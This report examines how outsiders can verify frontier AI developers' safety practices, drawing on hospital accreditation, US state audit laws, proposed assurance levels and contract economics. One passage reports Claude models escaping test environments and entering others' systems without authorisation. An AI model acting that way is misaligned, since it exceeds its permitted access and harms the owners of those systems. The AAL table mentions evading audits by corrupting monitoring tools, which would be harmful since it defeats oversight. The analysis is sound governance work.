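# External accreditation, contracts and market pressure as ways to assure the safety practices of AI developers

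## What assurance means and who provides it

Assurance is an outsider's grounds for believing that an organisation's safety practices are what it says they are. Patients need it from hospitals and passengers need it from airlines because they cannot inspect the ward or the hangar themselves. Companies that develop advanced AI now face the same demand. Under a voluntary White House accord, six US companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The demand is strongest for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

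Three arrangements can provide assurance. In accreditation, a recognised outside body periodically assesses a whole organisation against published standards, and can grant, limit or withdraw its accreditation. In contractual oversight, a buyer, funder or insurer writes safety duties, inspection rights and remedies into an agreement. Under market pressure, a developer gains or loses customers, staff, investment and reputation because of what outsiders learn about its safety practices.

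### Why safety is hard to judge from outside

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows much more than the other about what is being sold. Health care is a standard example. Montagu (2003), in *Accreditation and Other External Quality Assessment Systems for Healthcare*, argued that this asymmetry makes buying care more expensive and less efficient for both large contractors and individual patients.

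An AI developer's customers are in a similar position. They can use the product and read what the company publishes about its tests. But as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. This also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because they spend more on safety while a careless rival can make the same claims for less money, and buyers can't tell the two apart.

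Publishing more would help, but only up to a point. Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because an account of how a model might help build a biological weapon would be useful to someone who wants to build one. Much of the rest needs an expert to interpret it, so someone has to examine both the withheld and the published information on the public's behalf.

Counting accidents is the obvious substitute for looking inside. It works tolerably well for frequent harms and badly for rare disasters, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that one company runs a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster each year and another runs a 1-in-1,000 chance. The probability of ten clean years is

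$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \quad \text{for the first, and} \quad 0.999^{10} \approx 0.99 \quad \text{for the second.}$$

A clean decade is thus almost as likely at the company with ten times the risk as at the other. To rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, an observer would need about 300 clean years, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, and AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

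Brundage and colleagues drew a lesson from aviation and nuclear power that near-misses are often early warnings of eventual failure. But the organisation involved usually sees them first and decides whether to tell anyone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. A developer that has reported no such incidents may have better controls, or it may have looked less carefully or disclosed less.

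Other industries mostly adopted external safety checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937.

### Who does the assessing

Standards bodies use the term "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements. The usual way to sort such assessments is by who performs them. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the three definitions:

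- **First-party assessment** is the work of the organisation that provides the thing under assessment.
- **Second-party assessment** is the work of a person or organisation with "a user interest" in it, which normally means the buyer.
- **Third-party assessment** is the work of a body independent of both the provider and the users.

A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities is doing first-party assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that much of the safety testing at frontier developers is still first-party. An internal audit team is also a first party, however separate it is from the engineers. A bank that sends its own security staff to examine a developer before signing a contract is a second party.

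According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration is generally thought good enough when the consequences of a failure are low, when suitable penalties exist for selling a faulty product, or when someone can take the product off the market. Frontier AI fits the first condition badly. The last condition can't be met if a model is stolen, because nobody can recall the stolen copy.

Contractual oversight is a form of second-party assessment. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), states that requirements can come from a contract as well as from a standard or a regulation. A buyer who writes a requirement into a contract can also check that the seller meets it. Insurers and funders fit the definition of a second party loosely, since they may never use the product, but they too have money at stake and negotiate their own terms. The buyer's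 findings tend to stay private. The standards vocabulary reflects this, since it calls a first-party statement a "declaration" and a third-party statement a "certification" but has no special name for a second-party statement. A contract can also require the seller to bring in an independent body to do the assessment, while the buyer remains responsible for enforcement.

Accreditation is third-party assessment. Market pressure falls outside this classification because no one is appointed to assess the developer. Customers, employees, investors and journalists respond to the information that reaches them, but none of them has a duty to investigate or a right to inspect the developer's premises. Market pressure therefore depends on other sources of information, such as a leak, an accident, a company's own report or an accreditor's published finding.

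Accreditation, contracts and market pressure are all used with hospitals. *Strengthening organizational performance through accreditation research* describes a typical accreditation, in which the hospital assesses itself, the accrediting body reviews its data, and surveyors then make a structured visit. The award lasts until the next periodic review. For contracts, Montagu lists several ways a government or other payer can use its purchasing power, including preferring accredited hospitals when it chooses contractors and paying them better rates. His example closest to market pressure is an advertising campaign that teaches the public to ask for certified facilities. Both the payer and the advertiser rely on someone else's assessment, which is common, so the three arrangements are harder to separate in a working health system than on paper.

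### Two meanings of accreditation

The word "accreditation" causes real confusion, because two professions use it for different things.

In health care, accreditation means assessing the organisation that does the work. Montagu gives four components: written and published standards, review by professional peers, an independent body to run the process, and the aim of helping the organisation to develop. He distinguishes accreditation from licensing, in which a government lets a hospital operate because it meets a minimum standard. Accreditors measure the hospital against the best standard it could realistically achieve, and raise that standard as hospitals improve.

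In the standards field, "accreditation" applies to the assessors. The 2004 edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, restricted the term to statements about bodies that assess conformity. Under this usage, a certification firm certifies a factory, and an accreditation body confirms that the certification firm is competent.

Hospitals use both systems, sometimes together. Shaw, Groene and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of certification and accreditation on quality management*, studied 73 European hospitals. Of these, 25 had or were preparing for health-care accreditation, 11 had or were preparing for certification under ISO 9001 (a general standard for quality management in any industry), 10 had both and 27 had neither. They also noted that a firm that issues ISO certificates must itself hold accreditation from an authorised national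 service, whereas health-care accreditors face no similar rule, although they can volunteer for review by an international society. For example, an association of the International Society for Quality in Health Care accredits the Quality and Accreditation Institute, an Indian body that accredits hospitals, according to WHO's *Health care accreditation in India*.

The same confusion over the word "accreditation" appears in AI policy. Brundage and colleagues call for a programme to accredit auditors, but their "frontier AI audit", which examines a company's practices as a whole, is closer to what a hospital manager would call accreditation. From here on in this report, "accreditation" has the hospital meaning, which is assessment of the developer itself. "Designation of assessors" means a public body's approval of those who may carry out assessments. "Certification" is narrower than accreditation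 and covers a named product or management system.

### Testing a model is not assessing a company

Most outside scrutiny of AI has so far consisted of testing models. An evaluator gets access to a model, often the same access as any paying customer, and tries to find out, for example, whether it can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that outsiders gave comparatively little attention to how developers govern risk, and that most assessments were done only once.

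A model test can be correct and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the assessor examines one part and treats the result as an assessment of the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

1. The assessor tests the flagship product, while the company also runs research versions, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions.
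2. The model stays the same and its surroundings change. Someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter, and last month's result no longer describes the system in use.
3. Each part is safe alone and the assembly is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an automated system that chains many steps together. The reverse also occurs, when good controls around a worrying model keep the risk low.
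4. The public service is well defended and the laboratory behind it is not. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without any of the company's safeguards.

The Claude incidents began in test environments, so an assessor who examined only the finished product, however thoroughly, would not have looked at where the problems started.

Model tests are still necessary, because nobody could judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate without knowing what its models can do. But developers' safety claims are largely about their conduct, and evidence about conduct is found in records, systems and the memories of staff.

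### What there is to assure

Five practices matter most at a frontier developer. For each, outsiders can ordinarily see much less than an assessor would need to see. The last column is based largely on the kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Practice | What outsiders ordinarily see | What an assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Security of models and research | The public service, and any theft that comes to light | Access to the systems that train models and store their weights, and to the rules on who may enter them |
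| Testing before release | The developer's published summary of its tests | Test logs, and the chance to repeat a sample of the tests |
| Limits on internal use | Very little | A list of models in use inside the company, their permissions, and records of how the company allocates its computing hardware |
| Incident reporting | Incidents that the company or a victim discloses | Internal incident records, and interviews with the staff who handled them |
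| Authority to stop a release | A written policy | Release checklists, records of past decisions and of warnings passed up the hierarchy, and interviews about what happened in practice |

The last row is probably the hardest to judge from a document. Even if a policy lets a safety team delay a launch, managers may still press the team to narrow its review or sign off early. An assessor can find this out only by tracing specific decisions and talking to the people involved.

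The value of a favourable finding depends on how deeply the assessor could investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on information the company chooses to provide. The next takes months or longer and draws on internal documents and interviews across several departments. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The top two levels are meant to catch deception as well, but Brundage and colleagues say they are not yet feasible.

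Supporters of accreditation, contracts and market pressure can accept nearly all of this and still disagree about which arrangement deserves trust. They disagree about whether outside assessors find the serious failures or mainly the ones that leave a paper trail. They also disagree about independence, since an assessor may depend on the organisation under assessment for fees or access, and a buyer may want the product too much to press a complaint. A third dispute is whether assessment improves safety, since an organisation can pass every inspection without becoming any safer, but can also improve because it expects one. Finally, most of the evidence comes from hospitals, nuclear plants and factories, which change slowly and have had decades to work out good practice. It is an open question how much of it applies to companies whose main product may be obsolete within a year.

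## The case for external accreditation

Supporters of accreditation want AI developers to go through a process like the one US hospitals have gone through for decades. The accreditor's decision affects how easily a hospital can collect government money. The details matter because a scheme for AI could copy the inspection but leave out whatever made hospitals take it seriously.

### How a hospital earns and keeps accreditation

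*The External Review of Hospital Quality* (1999), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examines the Joint Commission, a private accreditation body. The Commission then accredited about 80% of the 6,200 hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. The study's figures date from the late 1990s, but the sequence of steps it describes is the usual one.

The cycle starts with standards, and the Joint Commission had more than 500 of them, covering 45 areas of performance. It developed them through committees that included medical associations, industry groups and the federal agency that ran Medicare. A hospital applied, paid a fee and learned the dates of its survey in advance. Many hospitals used the time to hire consultants for a mock survey, update their manuals and train staff on the standards.

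The site visit lasted two to five days, depending on the size of the hospital. Experienced nurses, doctors and administrators worked through a fixed timetable of sessions, typically 45 to 60 minutes each. They read fire drill logs and checked the expiry dates on medicines and how staff recorded drug allergies. At one hospital a surveyor read the minutes of the ethics committee and then asked nurses on the wards about the last cases they had referred to it.

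Surveyors then reported where the hospital fell short. Organisations usually respond with a correction plan, and the accreditor checks that they have carried it out. The Joint Commission could grant accreditation with commendation or a lower grade, which might come with recommendations for improvement. A single deficiency could rule out commendation. Accreditation lasted three years, and then the hospital had another full survey. In between, the Joint Commission made one-day visits to about 5% of its hospitals at 24 to 48 hours' notice, and relied on hospitals to report and analyse their own serious accidents.

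An accreditor can also withdraw accreditation from an organisation that leaves serious faults uncorrected. In practice, nearly every US hospital passed. Of those surveyed between May 1995 and June 1998, 99% received one of two grades on a five-grade scale. This could mean that US hospitals were uniformly good or that the surveys missed serious failures.

### Deemed status

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it required participating hospitals to meet minimum health and safety conditions. The same Act treated any hospital accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body, as meeting those conditions. This arrangement, called deemed status, let hospitals use accreditation to qualify for public money.

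Medicare spent more than $80 billion on inpatient acute care in 1997, an average of roughly $13 million per participating hospital.

A hospital could refuse accreditation and still join Medicare if it passed an inspection by a state agency, as 1,442 hospitals had done. A hospital that lost accreditation therefore faced a public inspection rather than an immediate loss of income. The arrangement put pressure on hospitals because few could manage without Medicare, and because the government could itself check any hospital that left the private system.

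### What supporters claim for it

The first part of the argument is that outside assessors can examine material that a company can't responsibly publish. To find the worst a model could do, for example, an assessor needs a version without its safety guardrails. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, hired hackers who test their defences, and firms considering buying them. In a merger, a "clean team" may read confidential files in an isolated digital room and then stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

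Brundage and colleagues want to borrow these methods. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Specialised hardware can also let an assessor test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. An outsider who reads only what a company publishes has no comparable way to respond when information is missing.

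Accreditation also avoids repeated audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit of moderate depth might cost $1 million or more, though they warn that the figure is very uncertain. If 200 banks, hospitals and government departments each commissioned one from the same developer, the audits would cost $200 million at that price, and 200 outside teams would need access to the developer's most sensitive systems. No developer would agree to that, and most of the buyers couldn't pay for it. A single assessment that all buyers can rely on gives a small clinic the same information as a large bank. It saves the most on questions that all buyers share, such as whether thieves could steal the model or whether the safety team can stop a release. A clinic would still have to check for itself that the model summarises patient notes correctly.

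The third advantage is that accreditors can update their standards faster than government can. The government published Medicare's conditions for hospitals in 1966, revised them in 1986 and was revising them again in 1999. By 1996, the Joint Commission had dropped 80% of the standards in its 1986 manual. People whom the HHS Office of Inspector General consulted said that one of accreditation's greatest strengths was this ability to improve standards without a long regulatory process, and even a critic of the Joint Commission admired its standards.

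An accreditor can also focus organizations on a particular problem without rewriting its standards. In the 1990s the Joint Commission told surveyors to concentrate on the use of physical restraints on patients. The surveyors found problems at 55% of the hospitals they surveyed between June 1995 and May 1997, and hospitals responded with projects to reduce restraint use.

Still, ten years to replace a rulebook is slow by the standards of AI, where Brundage and colleagues expect capabilities to change within months. The hospital evidence supports the claim that a private body can move faster than a government, but it doesn't show that one can keep up with AI developers.

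### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how long the assessors stay, what they can see, and how much dishonesty by the company it would take to invalidate their conclusions.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
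| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a limited amount of internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
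| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen audit teams; tamper-evident logs on all computing hardware; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

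Brundage and colleagues illustrate the differences between the levels with example conclusions for each. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reran the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for a particular launch. An AAL-3 auditor could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which no party trusts any other, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

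An AAL-1 audit takes longer than a hospital survey did, but it covers only one system and provides little information about the company that built it. The conclusion of an AAL-2 audit is partly about the company's conduct, so accreditation in the proper sense begins at about that level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if someone invested in common methods and in protecting developers' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments started soon.

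They also reject the fixed term of hospital accreditation, because a finding about an AI system can go out of date within days. Under their plan, a certification would state what it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and the auditor would downgrade or suspend it if any of these changed materially. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review of them once or twice a year would be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would track the system's behaviour daily.

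There is no agreed definition of a material change. If the threshold is too low, a developer that updates its products every week will never hold a valid certification for long, and if it is too high, the certification will describe a system the developer no longer runs.

Finally, auditors need oversight too. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. It could also pay better than the government, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

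### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, go further and propose turning private assessors into regulators. They see two weaknesses in existing policy. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures can't turn broad aims into technical rules fast enough. The second, the democratic deficit, arises when governments hand the job to industry standards bodies, where engineers mostly employed by the companies concerned settle questions that voters ought to control.

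Hadfield and Clark contrast AI standards with the safety standards that the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced in 1836 for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes an automated hiring decision unfair. ISO has still published a technical report on measuring bias in AI. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's 14 AI standards, on terms that forbade them to share the text.

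In a regulatory market, the work falls to three parties:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. They can then write rules, monitor companies and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines.
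3. Each company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.

With self-driving cars, for example, a private regulator might collect data from its clients' vehicles, use machine learning to spot driving that raises the risk of a crash, and require changes. The government would track crashes among that regulator's clients and could suspend, restrict or revoke the regulator's licence if there were too many. It wouldn't need to understand the regulator's method.

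Companies that can choose their regulator might pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark argue that licensing prevents this because the government sets the quality of results that every regulator must achieve, so regulators can compete only on cost and efficiency. This works only if the government can measure those results and is willing to revoke licences. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need new technical expertise, and that each field would need enough regulators to make the threat of revocation realistic. If one regulator held most of the market, revoking its licence would leave its clients without a regulator, so the government might cap the share of companies that any one regulator could serve.

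Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find ways of making it misbehave. They would move at least some of this work from developers to independent firms that are licensed by the government and accountable to it.

This approach suits frontier AI less well than cars because AI disasters, unlike crashes, are too rare to use as a measure of a regulator's performance. The government would have to license regulators on a substitute measure, perhaps how often testers get past a model's safeguards, and regulators would then have a reason to improve that number rather than safety. The market would also be tiny. Only six companies have signed the White House accord, so several competing regulators would have few customers, although one licensed in several countries could serve more.

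The proposal predates most of the AI systems it would now cover. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) described the same three parties. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the companies required to buy the service.

### The arrangements now in place

No government has adopted a regulatory market for frontier AI, and no accreditor yet offers developers a status comparable to that of an accredited hospital. The measures that exist as of December 2026 are two California laws about assessors, an Illinois law about audits and a voluntary national accord.

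Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". These are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The agency must publish its criteria and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

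An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. It may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that account for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, among other failings. Once designated, an assessor reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that could affect its independence.

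The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these assessors or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible. The nearest thing to an incentive is a clause on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A good audit therefore gives a developer one more piece of evidence to put before a court, which is much weaker than deemed status, under which an accredited hospital counted as meeting Medicare's conditions.

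Newsom signed a companion law, California's AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, a technology news site, it creates a state registry where businesses will be able to find AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the site she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI welcomed both laws but said it would rather see assessments required at the federal level.

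In July 2026, Illinois's SB 315 made it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must retain an auditor annually from 1 January 2028. It adds that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

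The auditor checks whether the developer has kept to its own safety framework, a document that developers must write, publish and comply with, and that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois requires the framework to cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Even so, a developer that promises little will find the audit easier to pass than one that promises a lot.

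According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor also cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report must be published and sent to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A finding that the developer broke its own framework could therefore lead directly to an enforcement case.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short statement of commitments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

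According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence, no testing method, no duty to publish and no penalty. But the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA reported that the companies agreed that by 31 December they would hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for putting certain internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. The companies are due to hire an auditor a month before they set the minimum standards that it would presumably check. That may let auditors influence the standards, but they will have no common standard to refer to when they agree the scope of their work.

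Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could meet the commitment to an outside audit with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. She would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent checks on the quality of audits. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules. But the gap is real, since the National Law Review's analysis also identifies it.

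The hospital scheme in the first row of this table is the late-1990s version.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who picks the assessor | What follows a failed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital accreditation | The accreditor; Congress and the health department set Medicare's minimum conditions | The hospital, which can choose state inspection instead | Correction, or loss of accreditation and a state inspection to stay in Medicare |
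| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for assessors; assessors propose their own methods | The developer, if it wants an audit | No penalty under the law; the audit may be relevant in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | The state sets standards for auditors | The business that wants an audit | Nothing in the registry itself, which lists auditors and gives developers no status |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer writes its framework on topics set by law | The developer, which must avoid auditors with a financial interest in it | A published summary and redacted report; possible penalties for violations |
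| White House accord | Each company, with shared standards to follow | The company | The board committee oversees repairs; no outside penalty |

### Audits without a status to lose

One objection is that none of the American AI arrangements is accreditation. A hospital that did badly enough could lose accreditation it needed, but an AI developer has no accredited status to lose.

The objection succeeds against the accord. A developer with a bad report has to answer to a committee of its own board, but it can keep the report private, so customers, insurers and regulators may never learn that anything was wrong.

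This argument has less force in Illinois, where the auditor's findings go to the public and a prosecutor every year. A developer there can't lose accreditation, but it can end up with a public record of breaking its own rules. The fine matters less, since $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that must be audited. The damage from the public record will depend on how much the developer can redact and how firm the commitments in its framework are.

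California's approach is to designate assessors, who can lose that designation for dishonesty or poor work. Hospital accreditation developed in a similar order, with the assessor established first. Congress could rely on the Joint Commission's verdict in 1965 because the Joint Commission was already accrediting hospitals. A government that tied large contracts to AI audits today would be relying on assessors whose competence nobody has yet established.

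Audits of AI developers still need a buyer or regulator that attaches consequences to the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require an audit at a stated assurance level before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. A developer that failed would lose sales, much as a hospital outside Medicare loses Medicare patients' fees. The assessors that California plans to designate could carry out the audits.

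The comparison with hospitals should also not be overstated. Nearly every hospital passed and few ever lost their accreditation, so the threat of losing it had most of its effect in the months before the visit, when managers were repairing faults and rehearsing. Supporters can reasonably hope for the same effect on AI developers, provided that such preparation improves safety and not just appearances.

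Procurement requirements would not constrain a developer that sells little or nothing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which they say does not prioritize releasing products. Such a company could build a very capable model without needing a government contract, and it would also avoid the Illinois audit until its revenue passed $500 million.

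## The case for contracts and insurance

A buyer who doubts a supplier's safety practices can hold back payment until the supplier settles those doubts. Buyers can do this without an accreditor or a new law, so supporters of contractual oversight think it can reach AI developers sooner than the audit schemes in California and Illinois.

### How a contract assures safety

A developer can usually rewrite its published safety policy whenever it likes. If it puts the policy in a contract, the customer can sue the developer for breaking it. A warranty is a statement of fact that the seller guarantees, for example that it has tested a model for specified dangerous abilities. If the statement is false, the buyer generally has a claim even if the seller believed it.

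A warranty lets the buyer complain if the seller breaks a promise, but on its own it gives the buyer little reason to believe the seller. Contracts therefore add reporting duties and inspection rights so that the buyer can check the seller's claims.

The NHS Standard Contract shows how these terms fit together. Local NHS bodies in England use it to buy care from hospitals, charities and private clinics. NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Standard Contract Service Conditions (Full Length)* (2026) has clauses on patient safety, payment and the duty of candour, which requires openness with patients when their care has harmed them. NHS England's *NHS Standard Contract 2026/27 Particulars (Shorter Form)* (2025) lists audit, liability and termination among the general conditions. The last column of this table gives possible equivalents for an AI buyer.

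| Type of term | NHS clause | What an AI buyer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Patient Safety | The developer tests each new version for listed dangers before the buyer receives it |
| Reporting | Duty of Candour | The developer tells the buyer about a serious incident within 72 hours |
| Inspection | Governance, Transaction Records and Audit | The buyer's assessor may read test logs and interview staff |
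| Withheld payment | Contract Management; Payment Terms | The buyer keeps back part of the fee until the developer fixes a fault |
| Damages | Liability and Indemnity | The developer pays for losses up to a stated cap |
| Ending the deal | Suspension; Termination | The buyer may stop using the system at once and recover prepaid fees |

NHS buyers apply the remedies in stages. A buyer that finds a failing sends the hospital a formal notice, and the two meet and agree a plan with dated milestones. Recent editions of the contract have let the buyer withhold up to 2% of the monthly payment for each missed milestone, capped at 10%. For a hospital that receives £10 million a month, that is up to £200,000 for one milestone and at most £1 million in total.

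The buyer can use a penalty of that size more than once, whereas it can hardly terminate its contract with the only emergency department in town. But even small penalties have a drawback. *Updates to the NHS Standard Contract 2026/27*, by the English law firm Anthony Collins, reports the objection that withholding money from a provider in financial distress pushes it into expensive borrowing. The evidence on whether payment terms improve care is mixed.

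### Why supporters want buyers to do the work

Buyers can tailor a contract's terms to their own use of AI, whereas an accreditor can't write a standard for every use. A clinic that uses AI to summarise patient notes needs to know how often the summaries leave out an allergy, while a bank may care more about leaks of customer data.

Buyers can also enforce their contracts themselves today, in court or through arbitration, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois audit law.

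Contracts can also change quickly. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every defence department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The order shows that buyers can use contracts to loosen safety limits quickly, as well as to tighten them.

Contracts also let developers disclose weaknesses confidentially. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argued that a company that publishes its systems' weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information they can use against it, while a rival that publishes little avoids this risk. They proposed independent certification as a solution. A contract can also solve the problem, because a developer can show its test failures to one customer under a duty of secrecy and win the sale. However, other customers learn nothing from this disclosure, and each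 must negotiate its own access.

Most buyers also lack the bargaining power to negotiate. A town council that wants a chatbot will normally get the developer's standard terms. Buyers can pool their demands, as clothing brands did with factory safety in the Bangladesh Accord, but they have to organise and agree on what to ask for.

### What no clause describes

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out something important, often because nobody can describe it precisely enough for a court to enforce. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses what this means for governments that buy services, with prisons as the main example. A contract that specifies the size of a cell still can't easily specify the judgement of a good guard, so a private operator may hire cheaper and less experienced guards without breaching it.

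In their model the supplier can put effort $e$ into cutting costs, which saves $c(e)$ but reduces the value of the service by $b(e)$. It can also put effort $i$ into improvements worth $\beta(i)$ to the buyer. If effort is measured in dollars, the best outcome for everyone together satisfies

$$c'(e) - b'(e) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta'(i) = 1,$$

where the primes mean the gain or loss from one more dollar of effort. In other words, the last dollar spent on either kind of effort should bring in exactly one dollar of benefit after counting the lost quality.

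A supplier on a fixed price keeps the whole saving and bears none of the lost quality. To profit from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The supplier therefore chooses

$$c'(e) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\beta'(i) = 1.$$

It cuts costs too far and improves the service too little.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen with AI. A group of hospitals pays a developer $10 million a year for a system. The contract requires 500 named tests before each update, and the developer runs them all. But no clause covers who investigates a strange result that still counts as a pass. The developer replaces the experienced staff who did this with an automated filter and saves $2 million a year. The yearly chance of a failure that costs patients and hospitals $150 million rises from 1% to 3%, so expected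 harm rises by

$$(0.03 - 0.01) \times \$150\text{ million} = \$3\text{ million}.$$

The change costs society $1 million a year more than it saves, and the developer has complied with the contract throughout.

The hospitals could ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses whether or not the developer broke a clause. Suppliers usually cap such promises. If the cap is one year's fees, the developer's expected cost rises by only 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, so the developer still gains $1.8 million from the cut. The cut stops being profitable only if the cap is above $100 million, or ten years of fees, because 2% of $100 million equals the $2 million saving.

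The developer also has less reason to make improvements. Suppose that better monitoring would cost the developer $800,000 and be worth $1.4 million to the hospitals. If the developer builds it first and then negotiates, an equal split of that value brings in $700,000, and the developer loses $100,000. It therefore doesn't build the monitoring, although building it would have left the developer and the hospitals $600,000 better off in total.

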